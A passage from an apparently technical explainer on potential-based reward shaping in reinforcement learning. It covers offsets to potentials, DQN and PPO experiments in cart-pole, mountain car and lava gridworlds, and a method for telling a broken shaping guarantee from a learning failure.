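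If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the agent's estimates start at zero, every potential should lie between 0 and 1. The potential of 1.5 in the waiting example is above this range, which is why the agent's first attempt at finishing lowers its estimate.

Adding a constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward for each non-final step by b. The best choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the ordinary reward per step. One experiment used a grid with γ = 0.95, a potential based on the true distance to the goal, and starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. With a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when b had the value this formula gives for the starting estimate. For a starting estimate of 1, that meant adding −1 to the potential. The optimal policy was the same in every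 case, so a check with a fixed number of training steps would have wrongly suggested that a correct potential broke the guarantee.

The offset can also harm learning, because terminal states must keep a potential of zero. When every step in the grid gave a reward of −1 instead, the matching b was about 1, which made the offset about −20. Every ending then gave a shaping reward of roughly +20, including the cut-off after 250 steps, which the program treated as a true ending. Some runs learned very quickly, while others kept returning to the state where an earlier episode had been cut off.

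Their tests with a neural network, DQN, used γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. In cart-pole, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, a zero or negative b made learning faster, and any positive b left performance close to zero. A b of 1 is an offset of −100. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent then starts with a value estimate of about −100 for keeping the pole up and 1 for dropping it at once. In mountain car, which gives a reward of −1 per step, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 did best.

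They also found a limit that no offset removes. When the potential is positive, the shaping reward is negative for any improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.5, that threshold is about 0.005, and a robot moving in small increments can easily fall below it. An exponential potential makes the threshold the same in every state. With their base of 32, it is about 0.003 on the original scale, which is lower than the linear potential's threshold only where the linear potential is above about 0.29.

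### Telling slow learning from a broken guarantee

If an agent fails, the reward may favour the wrong behaviour, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find the behaviour that the reward favours. Gleave and colleagues point out that training an agent and watching it doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, a practitioner can compare the failing agent's discounted shaped return with that of a policy known to solve the task, such as a scripted one or an agent trained without shaping, using the same start states for both.

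If the failing agent has the higher shaped return, the reward favours its behaviour and the guarantee is broken. The waiting example without the discount fails this way. If the known good policy has the higher shaped return, the reward ranks the two correctly and the agent has failed to learn. This is the case for the looping agents described above, whose shaped return is 0.96 against 1.78 for the good policy. The comparison covers only these two behaviours, so it works best together with the return-difference test.

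Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how similar the two kinds of failure can look. They fixed their conditions and statistical tests in advance and did 160 training runs with proximal policy optimisation, ten for each condition. In one task, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single opening. They tested a potential based on straight-line distance, one based on the shortest path round the lava, and a bonus that rewarded straight-line progress but did not penalise retreat. The table gives the results with the 7 × 7 view.

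| Shaping | Success rate averaged over training | Runs that never learned | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Potential, straight-line distance | 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Potential, shortest path | 0.84 | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for progress only | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

The bonus broke the guarantee. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two cells can earn about 2.0 after discounting, more than the goal is worth. The bonus failed in all ten runs here and in ten more on a version with a wall instead of lava. The straight-line potential keeps the guarantee, but it pointed the agents at the lava instead of the opening, and their average was not significantly different from that of the unshaped agents.

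The straight-line potential also more than doubled the early deaths. The potential is negative and rises to zero in the lava, so halfway to the goal a step into lava earns about +0.5 at once, compared with about +0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards total the same for dying as for reaching the goal, so the optimal policy still avoids the lava. If deaths rise early in training, a practitioner should expect them to fall again if the shaping is correct. But the guarantee doesn't prevent those early deaths, which matters when each one does real damage, as with a physical robot.

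Neither explanation fully fits one result. In the task with a wall and the smaller 5 × 5 view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential went round in loops and never learned, and the other seven reached success rates between 0.94 and 1.00. None of the unshaped runs failed. Most runs succeeded with the same reward, so the failures probably didn't come from a reward that favours looping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the small positive reward for each step far from the goal. They added 1 to the potential, which turns that reward into a small penalty, but 2 of 10 new runs still failed.

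They suggest two untested causes. The critic may be unable to learn the shaped values from such a small view, and reward normalisation may distort the shaping. The first would be a failure of condition 5, which the return-difference test can't detect. To test it, a practitioner could give the critic the current potential as an extra input and leave the agent's view and the reward unchanged. If the loops disappear, the critic's missing information was the cause. To test the second, the practitioner could train with unnormalised rewards, or normalise only the base reward and add the shaping afterwards.
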